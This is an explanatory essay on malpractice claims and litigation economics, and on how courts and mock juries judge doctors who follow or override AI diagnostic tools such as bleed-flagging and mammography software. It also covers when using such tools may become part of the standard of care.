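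More recent American figures come from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments. *Product and Equipment Coding in National Practitioner Data Bank Malpractice Payment Reports* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) counts 54,351 payments on behalf of doctors from 2019 to 2025, or nearly 7,800 a year. The typical payment was about $265,000, but the exact figure is unknown because the register publishes ranges instead of exact sums. Nearly a third of the payments concerned a death. The register records only payments made for an individual practitioner, so it misses those made for a hospital alone. Even so, 7,800 a year for the whole country is far fewer than the 27,000 negligent injuries that the Harvard researchers estimated for one state in one year.

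The average malpractice payment was 16.3 per cent higher in 2021–2025 than in the previous five years, according to *Exploring the National Practitioner Data Bank*, an analysis by the MPL Association, the malpractice insurers' trade body. Over the same period the number of paid claims fell by 23 per cent in New York and rose by 54 per cent in New Mexico, so a national trend can be a poor guide to any one state.

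England keeps better records because one public body, NHS Resolution, handles claims against the health service. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) lists 15,236 new clinical claims and reported incidents, the most for several years, received on average three years after the event. NHS Resolution resolved 11,841 claims during the year, 84 per cent of them without court proceedings, and paid damages in 56 per cent. Only 16 clinical claims went to trial, and patients lost ten of them. Payments came to £3.24 billion, including £2.43 billion in damages and £810 million in legal costs for both sides. NHS Resolution acknowledges that claims represent only a fraction of incidents.

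### A lawyer's arithmetic

An American lawyer who takes on the invented stroke case risks her own money. For illustration, the damages are $1,000,000 and her fee is one third. She advances $100,000 for experts, records and other expenses, and recovers it from the award only if the patient wins. That amount is realistic for a case that goes to trial, since the insurers in the closed-claims study spent an average of $112,968 defending such cases.

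If the lawyer has a 50 per cent chance of winning, her expected gain is half the difference between the $333,333 fee she could earn and the $100,000 she could lose, or about $117,000. She breaks even at about a 23 per cent chance of winning, which is the $100,000 at risk divided by the sum of that money and the fee.

| Chance of winning (illustrative) | Damages of $1,000,000 | Damages of $200,000 |
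|---|---|---|
| 50% | $117,000 gain | $17,000 loss |
| 25% | $8,000 gain | $58,000 loss |
| 10% | $57,000 loss | $83,000 loss |
| Break-even chance | 23% | 60% |

A small claim therefore has to be very strong for a lawyer to take it. At $265,000, the typical payment in the federal data, she needs a 53 per cent chance of winning to break even. If she also counts 500 hours of her own time on the $1,000,000 case, at the $200 an hour she could have earned elsewhere, the break-even chance doubles to 46 per cent. An early settlement lowers the break-even chance, because she won't have spent the full $100,000.

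The patient has to prove both breach and causation, so the lawyer multiplies the chances of proving each. Suppose the patient has a 60 per cent chance of proving that a correct report would have prevented the harm. If the bleed was plainly visible on the scan, the chance of proving that the radiologist was negligent might be 70 per cent. The overall chance is 42 per cent, and the lawyer's expected gain is $82,000.

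The headache patient has the same brain damage and, say, the same 60 per cent chance of proving causation. But the doctor followed accepted practice, which might cut the chance of proving breach to 15 per cent. The overall chance of winning is then 9 per cent, and the lawyer's expected loss is $61,000. To break even, the lawyer would need a 38 per cent chance of proving breach, which is unlikely if her own expert concedes that most doctors would have done the same. Most patients in this position will never find a lawyer, which may be one reason so few cases like *Helling* reach a court.

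Low damages, like accepted practice, can make a case unprofitable for a lawyer. Suppose the radiologist missed the same visible bleed in an 80-year-old, who has no earnings to lose and fewer years of care ahead. If the damages were $200,000, a lawyer with a 42 per cent chance of winning would expect to lose $30,000. A sensible lawyer would decline the case, although the negligence is identical. The Colorado data show this pattern.

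In England, by contrast, small claims can be worth bringing for lawyers because the NHS pays most of a successful claimant's legal costs in addition to the damages. Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines* reports that in claims worth up to £25,000, the NHS paid the patients' lawyers an average of £30,264.

### How juries treat doctors

The lawyer's estimate also depends on the jury, and jurors are harder on patients than many doctors believe. According to the research that Peters assembles, doctors win about half of the trials that medical reviewers thought they should lose and 70 to 80 per cent of the close ones. Patients suing doctors win about half as often as people who bring other injury claims to trial, and about half as often before a jury as before a judge. One researcher excluded trials that were only about the amount of damages and found that patients had won 11 per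 cent of the rest.

Insurers settle many of the strong claims before trial, so patients' low win rates don't prove that juries favour doctors. In the closed-claims study, 10 per cent of the claims with error went to a verdict, and patients won 43 per cent of those verdicts. Of the claims without error, 23 per cent went to a verdict, and patients won 9 per cent of those. The trade publication Becker's ASC reports similar results for claims closed between 2016 and 2018, with 65 per cent dropped or dismissed and defendants winning 89 per cent of trials.

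Doctors win half of the trials that reviewers thought they should lose, and the selection of cases cannot easily explain this. Some of those patients may have had weak evidence of causation, which a reviewer looking at the quality of care would miss. Peters suggests that doctors have better lawyers and experts, that the public distrusts patients who sue, and that jurors who can't decide between two experts find for the defendant. The law requires those jurors to do so, since the patient has the burden of proof.

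### Fear of lawsuits and defensive medicine

Doctors fear lawsuits far more than the low rate of claims seems to justify. According to the American Medical Association (2026), 1.8 per cent of American physicians were sued in the year before its 2024 survey, but 28.7 per cent had been sued at some point in their careers. The association's *AMA research details toll of broken medical liability system* puts the career figure at 59.6 per cent for obstetricians and gynaecologists. The career figure for all physicians was 34 per cent in 2016, so the risk is falling.

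Even if nearly all negligently injured patients never sue, a doctor who treats thousands of people over a career may well be sued at least once, possibly by a patient who was treated properly. Insurance normally covers the damages but not the lost time, the stress or the harm to the doctor's reputation. Any payment also goes on the federal register, which hospitals consult. Doctors also hear about the largest awards. The Doctors Company's *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising*, an insurer's analysis, reports that the average of the 50 biggest malpractice verdicts rose from $32.6 million in 2022 to $50 million in 2025, though the typical payment is less than one per cent of the 2025 average.

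It is harder to establish whether this fear changes treatment. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2005) reports that 93 per cent of 824 Pennsylvania specialists surveyed in high-risk fields said they practised defensive medicine, commonly by ordering unnecessary scans. But the state was in an insurance crisis, and doctors who wanted the law changed had a reason to say yes. A doctor may also order a scan for several reasons at once, including reassurance and payment, and not know which one decided it.

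*Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares the treatment of patients who could sue with that of patients who could not, rather than asking doctors. American service members on active duty could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals. Family members treated in the same hospitals could, and so could service members treated in civilian ones. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved service members into civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. Where patients could not sue, spending on hospital care was about 5 per cent lower, and the researchers detected no harm to patients' health.

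This is the best evidence that defensive medicine exists, though the researchers call it suggestive. Five per cent of hospital spending is a lot of money, but far less than one would expect if 93 per cent of doctors regularly ordered unnecessary care. The figure may be too low for ordinary practice. A family that sues over care in a military hospital sues the government, not the doctor, so military doctors probably worry less about claims. The study also compared some liability with none, whereas most proposed reforms would only make claims harder to bring or less valuable, so they would probably save less than 5 per cent. They would also turn away some of the few negligently injured patients who now claim.

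## Judging a clinician who followed or overrode an AI tool

If a doctor overrides an AI recommendation that turns out to be right, the patient's lawyer will tell the jury about it, and if she follows one that turns out to be wrong, she has to explain why she trusted it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

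Courts have given almost no guidance on how to judge a clinician who followed or overrode an AI tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. For now, lawyers have to rely on general malpractice doctrine and on experiments in which doctors or members of the public judge hypothetical cases.

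### What doctrine predicts

In a 2019 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen distinguished eight scenarios by whether the tool recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The table applies their analysis to a woman with ovarian cancer, using doses from a later experiment. The standard dose of her chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual one is 4,500 mg, and one of them will help her while the other will injure her.

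| Tool recommends | Right for her? | Doctor's response | Result | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | Yes | Follows, gives 900 mg | Good | No |
| 900 mg | Yes | Overrides, gives 4,500 mg | Injury | Probably |
| 900 mg | No | Follows, gives 900 mg | Injury | No |
| 900 mg | No | Overrides, gives 4,500 mg | Good | No |
| 4,500 mg | Yes | Follows, gives 4,500 mg | Good | No |
| 4,500 mg | Yes | Overrides, gives 900 mg | Injury | No |
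| 4,500 mg | No | Follows, gives 4,500 mg | Injury | Probably |
| 4,500 mg | No | Overrides, gives 900 mg | Good | No |

A patient who comes to no harm has no claim, so only the four cases that end in injury matter. Accepted practice protects the doctor if the injured patient received 900 mg but not if she received 4,500 mg, whatever the tool recommended. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the scholars' conclusion that the safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool" for decisions the doctor would have made anyway.

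Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) warn in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that doctors who face liability for departing from standard practice are likely to reject an AI tool's surprising recommendations, including correct ones. That wastes the tool's most valuable advice. Suppose it recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who gives everyone the standard dose injures 80 patients and is liable to none of them, while a doctor who always follows the tool injures only 20 but may be liable to all 20.

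An American doctor who followed the tool could argue that a respectable minority of colleagues would have done the same, and that argument gets easier as more competent doctors use such tools. The same rule protects doctors who keep to the older practice. This helps explain the prediction, in the 2019 article that HealthExec quotes, that courts will probably accept reliance on AI as a defence long before they hold a doctor liable for rejecting its advice. In England, a responsible body of medical opinion could also protect the doctor, but its reasons would need a logical basis under *Bolitho*. The software's recommendation is a weak reason if nobody can explain why the software made it.

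### Two experiments about a dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the doctrine on American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of the four versions in which the cancer patient comes to harm. In the scenario, the hospital routinely used the tool, which had all necessary regulatory approvals. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. About 2,000 people finished, and the researchers excluded a third of them, nearly all for failing comprehension questions. The results held when those people were included.

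The participants' scores suggest that jurors consider whether a doctor followed the tool as well as whether she gave standard care. The standard 900 mg dose scored 5.77 when she followed the tool and 4.55 when she overrode it. The unusual 4,500 mg dose scored 5.09 when she followed the tool and 3.87 when she overrode it. Following the tool therefore raised the score by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Under malpractice doctrine alone, a doctor should override a tool that recommends the unusual dose, but the participants slightly preferred her to follow it.

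Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. In 2023 and 2024 they also tested 248 doctors from four German university hospitals. In Germany, doctors' opinions matter more than the public's because judges rely on court-appointed experts. The researchers asked the lay participants to imagine themselves as jurors and the doctors as experts, and told everyone that the treatment had caused the harm.

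| Average rating (1 to 7) | 900 mg, following the tool | 4,500 mg, following the tool | 900 mg, overriding the tool | 4,500 mg, overriding the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

The doctors' second score appears in the article as 60.07, which is impossible on a 7-point scale. It is evidently a misprint for 6.07, which fits the article's other statistics.

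Tacconelli and colleagues present the American result as a replication, and the four scores are in the same order as in 2020. But the tool's support raised the score by only 0.42 points, about a third of the 2020 effect. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would strengthen as its use spread. The question's wording changed slightly between the experiments, so the smaller effect may not reflect a change in public opinion, but it does not support the prediction.

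The 2026 article also concludes that people find it equally reasonable to follow or to override an unusual recommendation. The statistical test for this counted any gap below half a standard deviation as no difference. That threshold is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.71-point gap between the highest and lowest American scores in 2023. The safer conclusion is that neither choice has a large advantage.

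The German doctors' answers are the most awkward for the doctrine. They rated following the tool's advice to give five times the usual dose as highly as following its advice to give the standard dose. The law's test is what competent peers accept, and these peers accepted a decision that would probably make the doctor liable under the 2019 analysis. They were also more lenient than the American public in general, by about two-thirds of a point. They worked in university hospitals, and many may have had no experience with this drug or with testifying in court. A cancer specialist who had seen the effects of a large overdose might have been less tolerant.

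### Experiments about a missed bleed

Choosing a dose is a treatment decision, and the doctor can't know in advance which dose will work. A radiologist who misses a bleed, by contrast, has failed to see something that was on the scan. If software flagged the bleed, the patient's lawyer can also argue that it was visible.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment on this by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In the experiment, 652 mock jurors read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who said no, and so sided with the patient.

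| What the mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The tool also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The tool also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The tool flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The tool flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI tool flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by nearly 17 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. When the tool missed the bleed too, the share fell by only six points, which could easily be chance. A radiologist therefore loses support when the software is right and gains little when it is wrong, unless the jury is told how often it errs. Brown University quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think "AI is magic".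 Telling participants the error rates had a smaller effect in the cancer case, perhaps because they thought a death from cancer was more serious.

The public may also expect more of doctors who use AI than doctors themselves do. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) reports a survey in which 66.0 per cent of the public and 57.3 per cent of physicians thought the physician should be responsible for an error in care that involved medical AI.

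If overriding a correct flag carries so much legal risk, radiologists may stop overriding flags. Baird told Penn State that this caution causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. The harm can be greater in a stroke, because a patient whom the radiologist wrongly reports as bleeding will not get t-PA. That patient would also have trouble proving causation, because the drug improves the outcome for only a minority of those who receive it. A radiologist who accepts a false flag is thus legally safer than one who overrides a correct flag, though either mistake may leave the patient disabled.

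### What the error rates mean

The researchers disclosed two rates. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that have no bleed, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that have one. These invented figures for 1,000 scans produce the rates in the experiment.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total | Share the tool got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% (false discovery rate) |
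| Not flagged | 8 | 792 | 800 | 1% (false omission rate) |

The tool found 100 of the 108 bleeds, and a flag raises a patient's chance of a bleed from about 11 per cent to 50 per cent. A radiologist who knew this would have good reason to look again before clearing the patient for a drug that makes bleeding worse. The mock jurors may have forgiven the radiologist for ignoring the tool because half its flags are wrong, which makes it sound no better than a coin toss. That figure helped the defence most in the experiment, but it is closer to evidence for the patient, and a competent expert on the patient's side would explain why to the jury. The defence can fairly use it only to show that overriding a flag isn't careless in itself, since a radiologist with this tool would be right to do so half the time.

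The false omission rate can mislead too, because it depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients. If only 10 scans in 1,000 showed a bleed, software that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of only 1 per cent. The false discovery rate also depends on how common the condition is. In the same group, the tool in the table would flag about 9 scans with a bleed and 111 without one, so more than 90 per cent of its flags would be false. A lawyer using an error rate therefore has to ask which patients it came from.

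Sometimes nobody at the hospital knows how often a tool is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used one company's warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had tested it. According to Sánchez, a later study of more than 38,000 hospital stays found that the system missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time can't work out these rates. Since courts judge doctors by what they knew or should have known, it would be harsh to blame an individual doctor for trusting the system before the study appeared, and much less harsh afterwards.

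### Reading the scan before seeing the result

Bernstein's team published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in 2026. This time the software always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always reported none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the software and then again after seeing the flag. According to AJMC, 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did when the radiologist had read it twice. The researchers had told the jurors that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances.

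The difference is large, and *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, puts the probability of getting it by chance at 0.0002. But the radiologist who read the scan twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the flag, and the preprint acknowledges that either feature could be responsible. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. That is hard to accept, since the radiologist contradicted the machine in both versions. Perhaps jurors thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care.

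The radiologist who did two readings was in roughly the same position as the one in the 2025 experiment who had no AI (52.9 per cent against 56.3). Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time a second reading takes against the lower legal risk.

Clinicians also have a medical reason to read an image before seeing the AI's suggestion. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it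 was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent.

A missing flag can also mislead readers. In another study, ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the software had missed. The typical reader found 71 per cent of them unaided and only 39 per cent with the software. Both studies included far more software errors than a working tool would make, so the figures overstate the effect in ordinary practice. Software still helps readers overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers.

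Either side in a lawsuit could use this research. The defence could argue that if most experienced radiologists follow a wrong suggestion, an ordinarily competent one acting with ordinary care might do so too, so the error was not negligent. The patient's lawyer would reply that the danger is well known and that ordinary care now includes guarding against it. The patient's argument seems stronger for tools like BriefCase, whose instructions leave the clinician responsible for viewing the full images. A radiologist who skimmed the scan because the software had found nothing was not using the tool as intended. The argument will also get stronger as radiologists learn about the research, since reading the scan before checking the software's result takes only a few minutes.

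Training does not replace that precaution. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who saw advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who saw unaltered advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to software or to a human expert.

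### How far to trust the mock jurors

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts on both sides, watch lawyers cross-examine them and deliberate together. This difference matters most where the evidence is easy to misread, as with the false discovery rate. It probably matters less for the finding that a correct AI flag hurts the radiologist's defence, because a defence expert would have difficulty making the jury forget the flag.

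The experiments are a poor guide to how often patients would win real trials. More than half of the mock jurors found against the radiologist even without AI, while real juries mostly favour doctors. The case descriptions also leave little doubt about whether a bleed was visible, which would be the main dispute in a real trial. The differences between versions are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because every version had the same faults.

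The dose experiments also differ from the scan experiments because their jurors judged a choice between two treatments, where the tool's recommendation worked like one more professional opinion. English judges make a similar distinction between treatment and pure diagnosis. A cancer doctor who overrides a tool and gives the standard dose can still point to colleagues who would have done the same, but a radiologist who overrides a correct flag cannot.

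### The three versions of the missed bleed

In the first version of the invented case, nobody used AI, and the dispute is about how visible the bleed was. In the second, the tool missed the bleed too. This does not excuse the radiologist, who had to read the scan anyway. The defence will argue that the bleed must have been faint if software built to find bleeds missed it. The multicentre study of emergency scans is a good answer to that argument, because the radiologists in it caught every bleed that the software missed.

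In the third version, the radiologist knew that the tool had flagged a bleed. The patient's expert will say that a competent radiologist would have checked the images again after that warning. But the flag doesn't prove that a person could have seen the bleed, and the defence will mention how often the tool raises false alarms.

The differences between the versions would also change a lawyer's expected gain from the $1,000,000 claim, with the same fee, expenses and 60 per cent chance of proving causation. If the mock jurors' percentages were the chance of proving breach, the lawyer's expected gain would be about $46,000 without AI, $30,000 if the tool also missed the bleed, and $90,000 if the tool flagged it. If the jury were told that half the flags are false, the $90,000 would fall to $27,000. If they were told that only 1 per cent of the tool's negative results are wrong, the $30,000 gain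 would become a loss of about $12,000.

These figures are too high, because real juries are more lenient towards doctors. If the chance of proving breach were halved in each version, the lawyer would expect to lose money on all of them, but only about $5,000 on the flagged one. A flag could therefore determine whether a patient finds a lawyer. It would also help to settle the case, since the defence's insurer can make the same calculation.

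The treating doctor's position changes only if she also saw the flag. If she knows the software flagged a bleed that the report doesn't mention, she has good reason to phone the radiologist before giving t-PA.

### What to write down when overriding a tool

The opinion article that Sánchez cites advises clinicians to be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the system produced it, and to record that reason. For the radiologist, a useful note might read: "Scan read at 14.06, before opening the alert. No bleed seen. Alert opened at 14.08 and all images reviewed again. Dense spot near the left ventricle is calcium, unchanged since the 2023 scan. Treating doctor told of the alert by phone at 14.12."

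The times show that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the flag and then looked again, as in the version of the 2026 experiment in which jurors were more lenient. The remark about calcium gives a reason that another radiologist can check against the images and that an English judge could test for a logical basis. The phone call lets the treating doctor decide whether to wait for a second opinion or another scan. If the radiologist turns out to be wrong, the note will make it much harder to call the decision careless, though the bleed will be just as visible on the scan.

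A bare entry such as "AI alert noted, disagree" may hurt the radiologist's defense, because it proves that the radiologist knew of the warning and gives no reason for dismissing it. Leaving the alert out is no safer if the software keeps its own log. The note also has to be short, because false alarms are common and writing a paragraph about each one would leave less time for reading scans.

A doctor who follows an unusual recommendation also needs a record, probably a fuller one, since accepted practice does not protect her. She should write down what in the patient's condition supports the recommendation and what evidence she has that the tool works for similar patients. In Britain, *Montgomery* also applies, so she would have to tell the cancer patient that the usual dose is 900 mg and she is proposing five times as much, and explain what could go wrong.

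## When using an AI tool becomes part of the standard of care

In the first version of the invented case, nobody used AI. Suppose a tool already on the market would have flagged the bleed. The patient could argue that reading the scan without the tool was negligent, even if a careful radiologist working unaided might have missed the bleed.

For now, a claim that a radiologist was negligent for not using an AI tool would probably fail, however accurate the tool is. A British radiologist need only show that a responsible body of colleagues still reads head CTs without AI. Under section 5 of the new American Restatement, the patient needs an expert to testify that radiologists no longer regard unaided reading as competent. Section 5 also takes account of available resources, so a radiologist whose hospital never bought the tool has another defence. Only a court willing to go as far as Washington's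 did in *Helling* would impose the duty before the profession accepted it.

In England, the patient could also argue under *Bolitho* that reading the scan without the tool was illogical. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA*, in which even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer a patient to hospital. But it is harder to call a doctor illogical for waiting to see whether a new program works, because doctors already knew what a hospital referral could achieve.

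### The route from trial to standard

A new tool usually goes through five stages, though not always in this order.

| Stage | Legal effect on a doctor who does not use the tool |
|---|---|
| Successful trials | The patient's expert has evidence to cite, but the doctor has no duty yet |
| Regulatory clearance | Doctors may lawfully use the tool, and a duty is hardly possible without this |
| Guideline recommendation | Strong evidence of breach if the guideline advises use, weak if it only permits it |
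| Insurance payment | The doctor can no longer easily plead cost |
| Common use | Usually decisive, unless the doctor had a good reason |

A guideline can change the standard of care before most doctors have changed their practice. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) gives the example of the automated defibrillator, which restarts a heart with an electric shock. Medical journals published the first articles on its clinical use in the late 1970s. It became the standard for first responders in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed it after studies showed that it saved lives.

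Without a guideline, courts can take longer to require a new tool. Froomkin and colleagues quote the view that American courts required X-rays for fractures "very quickly", but the cases they cite suggest a slower pace. In 1910, fifteen years after the discovery of X-rays, a Washington court did not treat the failure to take one as clear negligence. In 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a claim. The duty was clearly established by 1961.

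Berz proposes three conditions for a duty to use AI in England: regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as NICE, and enough published information for doctors to judge the tool's purpose, data and limits. If a tool met all three, a doctor who did not use it would have to explain why. Good reasons would include that the patient refused or was unlike the patients the tool was designed for, but general unease would not be enough.

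The first two conditions fit the way English judges already treat guidelines. The third is more of a proposal, because responsible doctors may accept a tool they know little about. Poor information about a tool would matter mainly as a reason for not using it.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Autonomous retinal screening has been through most of these stages. In the trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR in 2018, the software detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. Two competing products have since reached the market, and most American insurers pay for the screening.

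The American Diabetes Association's guideline *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) calls retinopathy screening with FDA-approved algorithms an "appropriate" strategy, provided that patients who need a full examination get a prompt referral. The recommendation has a B, the guideline's second-highest evidence grade. The guideline still recommends that an eye professional carry out the first examination, when type 2 diabetes is diagnosed or five years after type 1 begins, and see patients who already have retinopathy at least once a year.

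The word "appropriate" protects a family doctor who uses the software, but it doesn't require anyone to use it. A doctor who refers every diabetic patient to an optometrist meets the standard without it. Arranging no eye examination at all falls below the standard, and the patient's lawyer wouldn't need to mention AI to argue that.

A duty to use the software could arise first in a case between these two. If a patient has missed three appointments with an eye specialist and the family practice has a camera and the software in the next room, an expert could reasonably testify that a competent doctor would have taken the photographs that day. The Association supports these programmes because they improve access. Retinal Physician reports about 233,000 ophthalmologists across 194 countries, most of them in rich countries, while about 80 per cent of people with diabetes live elsewhere.

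The defence could also quote the Association, which states that photographs are "not a substitute" for full examinations and that the benefits and best use of this type of screening are not yet fully known.

### AI-supported mammography

Mammography has stronger trial evidence but less settled guidance. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women compared this with having software send most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskier ones to two, and mark suspicious areas for the radiologists.

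Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in the *Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after screening has found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
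| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 76 more cancers. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

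The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The interval rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, which brings total cancers, including those found at screening, to 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. The software most likely helped to find extra cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some of those would have become dangerous later, and early treatment may save those women, but others might never have caused harm. The trial does not show how many lives AI support saves.

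These figures would also make it hard for a patient to prove causation. Suppose two radiologists working without AI missed a woman's cancer. AI support would have found about a quarter of the cancers that ordinary reading missed, judging by the trial's sensitivity figures, or about an eighth, judging by its interval cancers. Both fractions are well below the "more likely than not" standard. Her lawyer would do better to run the software on her stored images and see whether it marks the tumour. As Froomkin and colleagues point out, such proof requires a record of the system as it was when her images were read, since a later version may be better.

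Screening bodies disagree about how to act on such evidence. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest adding AI to double reading but advise against replacing double reading with one radiologist and AI. Both recommendations are conditional and based on very low-certainty evidence. Neither describes the MASAI method, in which the software determines how many radiologists read each mammogram. New Italian guidelines recommend that method, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, but they are not binding.

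Britain is still testing AI in breast cancer screening. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* presents its results as filling some of the evidence gaps identified by the UK National Screening Committee. In another study, at 12 London sites, software took an average of 17.7 minutes to complete a reading, compared with 2.08 days for the first human reader, but it recalled more women (HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*).

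A much larger trial, EDITH, plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. One group will have AI in place of the second reader, another will have AI sort the mammograms as in Sweden, and a third will have two human readers (ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, 2025). The trial is due to finish in December 2028. If women opt out beforehand, two NHS experts will read their images without AI (University of Warwick, 2026). As long as the NHS offers unaided double reading to a third of the women in its own trial and to everyone who opts out, a British patient could hardly persuade a judge that the practice is negligent.

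### General models

Doctors can also consult general AI models, which are not designed for one particular disease. Microsoft tested a system built on such models on difficult diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A commentary published by CAFE reports that it solved about 80 per cent of 56 cases, against 20 per cent for experienced doctors. Unlike in practice, the doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague. Berz cites a separate analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups of AI models beat 85 per cent of doctors and groups that combined people with AI did best.

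Evidence from real patients is more useful to a court. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 visits. Some clinicians used a general-purpose AI model that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without the tool. The study did not show that patients of clinicians with the tool recovered better, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

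None of this yet gives a patient much support for a malpractice claim against a doctor who didn't use such a model. The American Diabetes Association's recommendation covers only algorithms that the FDA has approved for reading retinal photographs, so it would not cover a general model that read them equally well. CAFE also cites a survey in which 66 per cent of American physicians used AI, but that figure includes use for paperwork, and using AI to write notes doesn't show that doctors think it careless to diagnose without it.

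### Whether the law will require machine diagnosis

Froomkin and colleagues argue that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use diagnostic software that is demonstrably better than they are. Software can analyse a scan from anywhere at little extra cost per patient, whereas many new treatments bring risks of their own and new equipment is expensive. Even MRI machines, which at first cost about $2 million plus another $1 million to install, became standard because many patients shared the expense. In states that apply a reasonable-care test, a doctor would have little excuse for not using the better tool. States that defer to custom would follow once use of the tool was common.

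The authors fear that hospitals would then see no reason to pay for both the software and a specialist, and so would employ and train fewer specialists. New software learns from medical records, which would increasingly contain diagnoses that older software had made. If the software always misread a certain set of symptoms, the records might contain nothing to correct the error, and a rule intended to protect patients could make their care worse.

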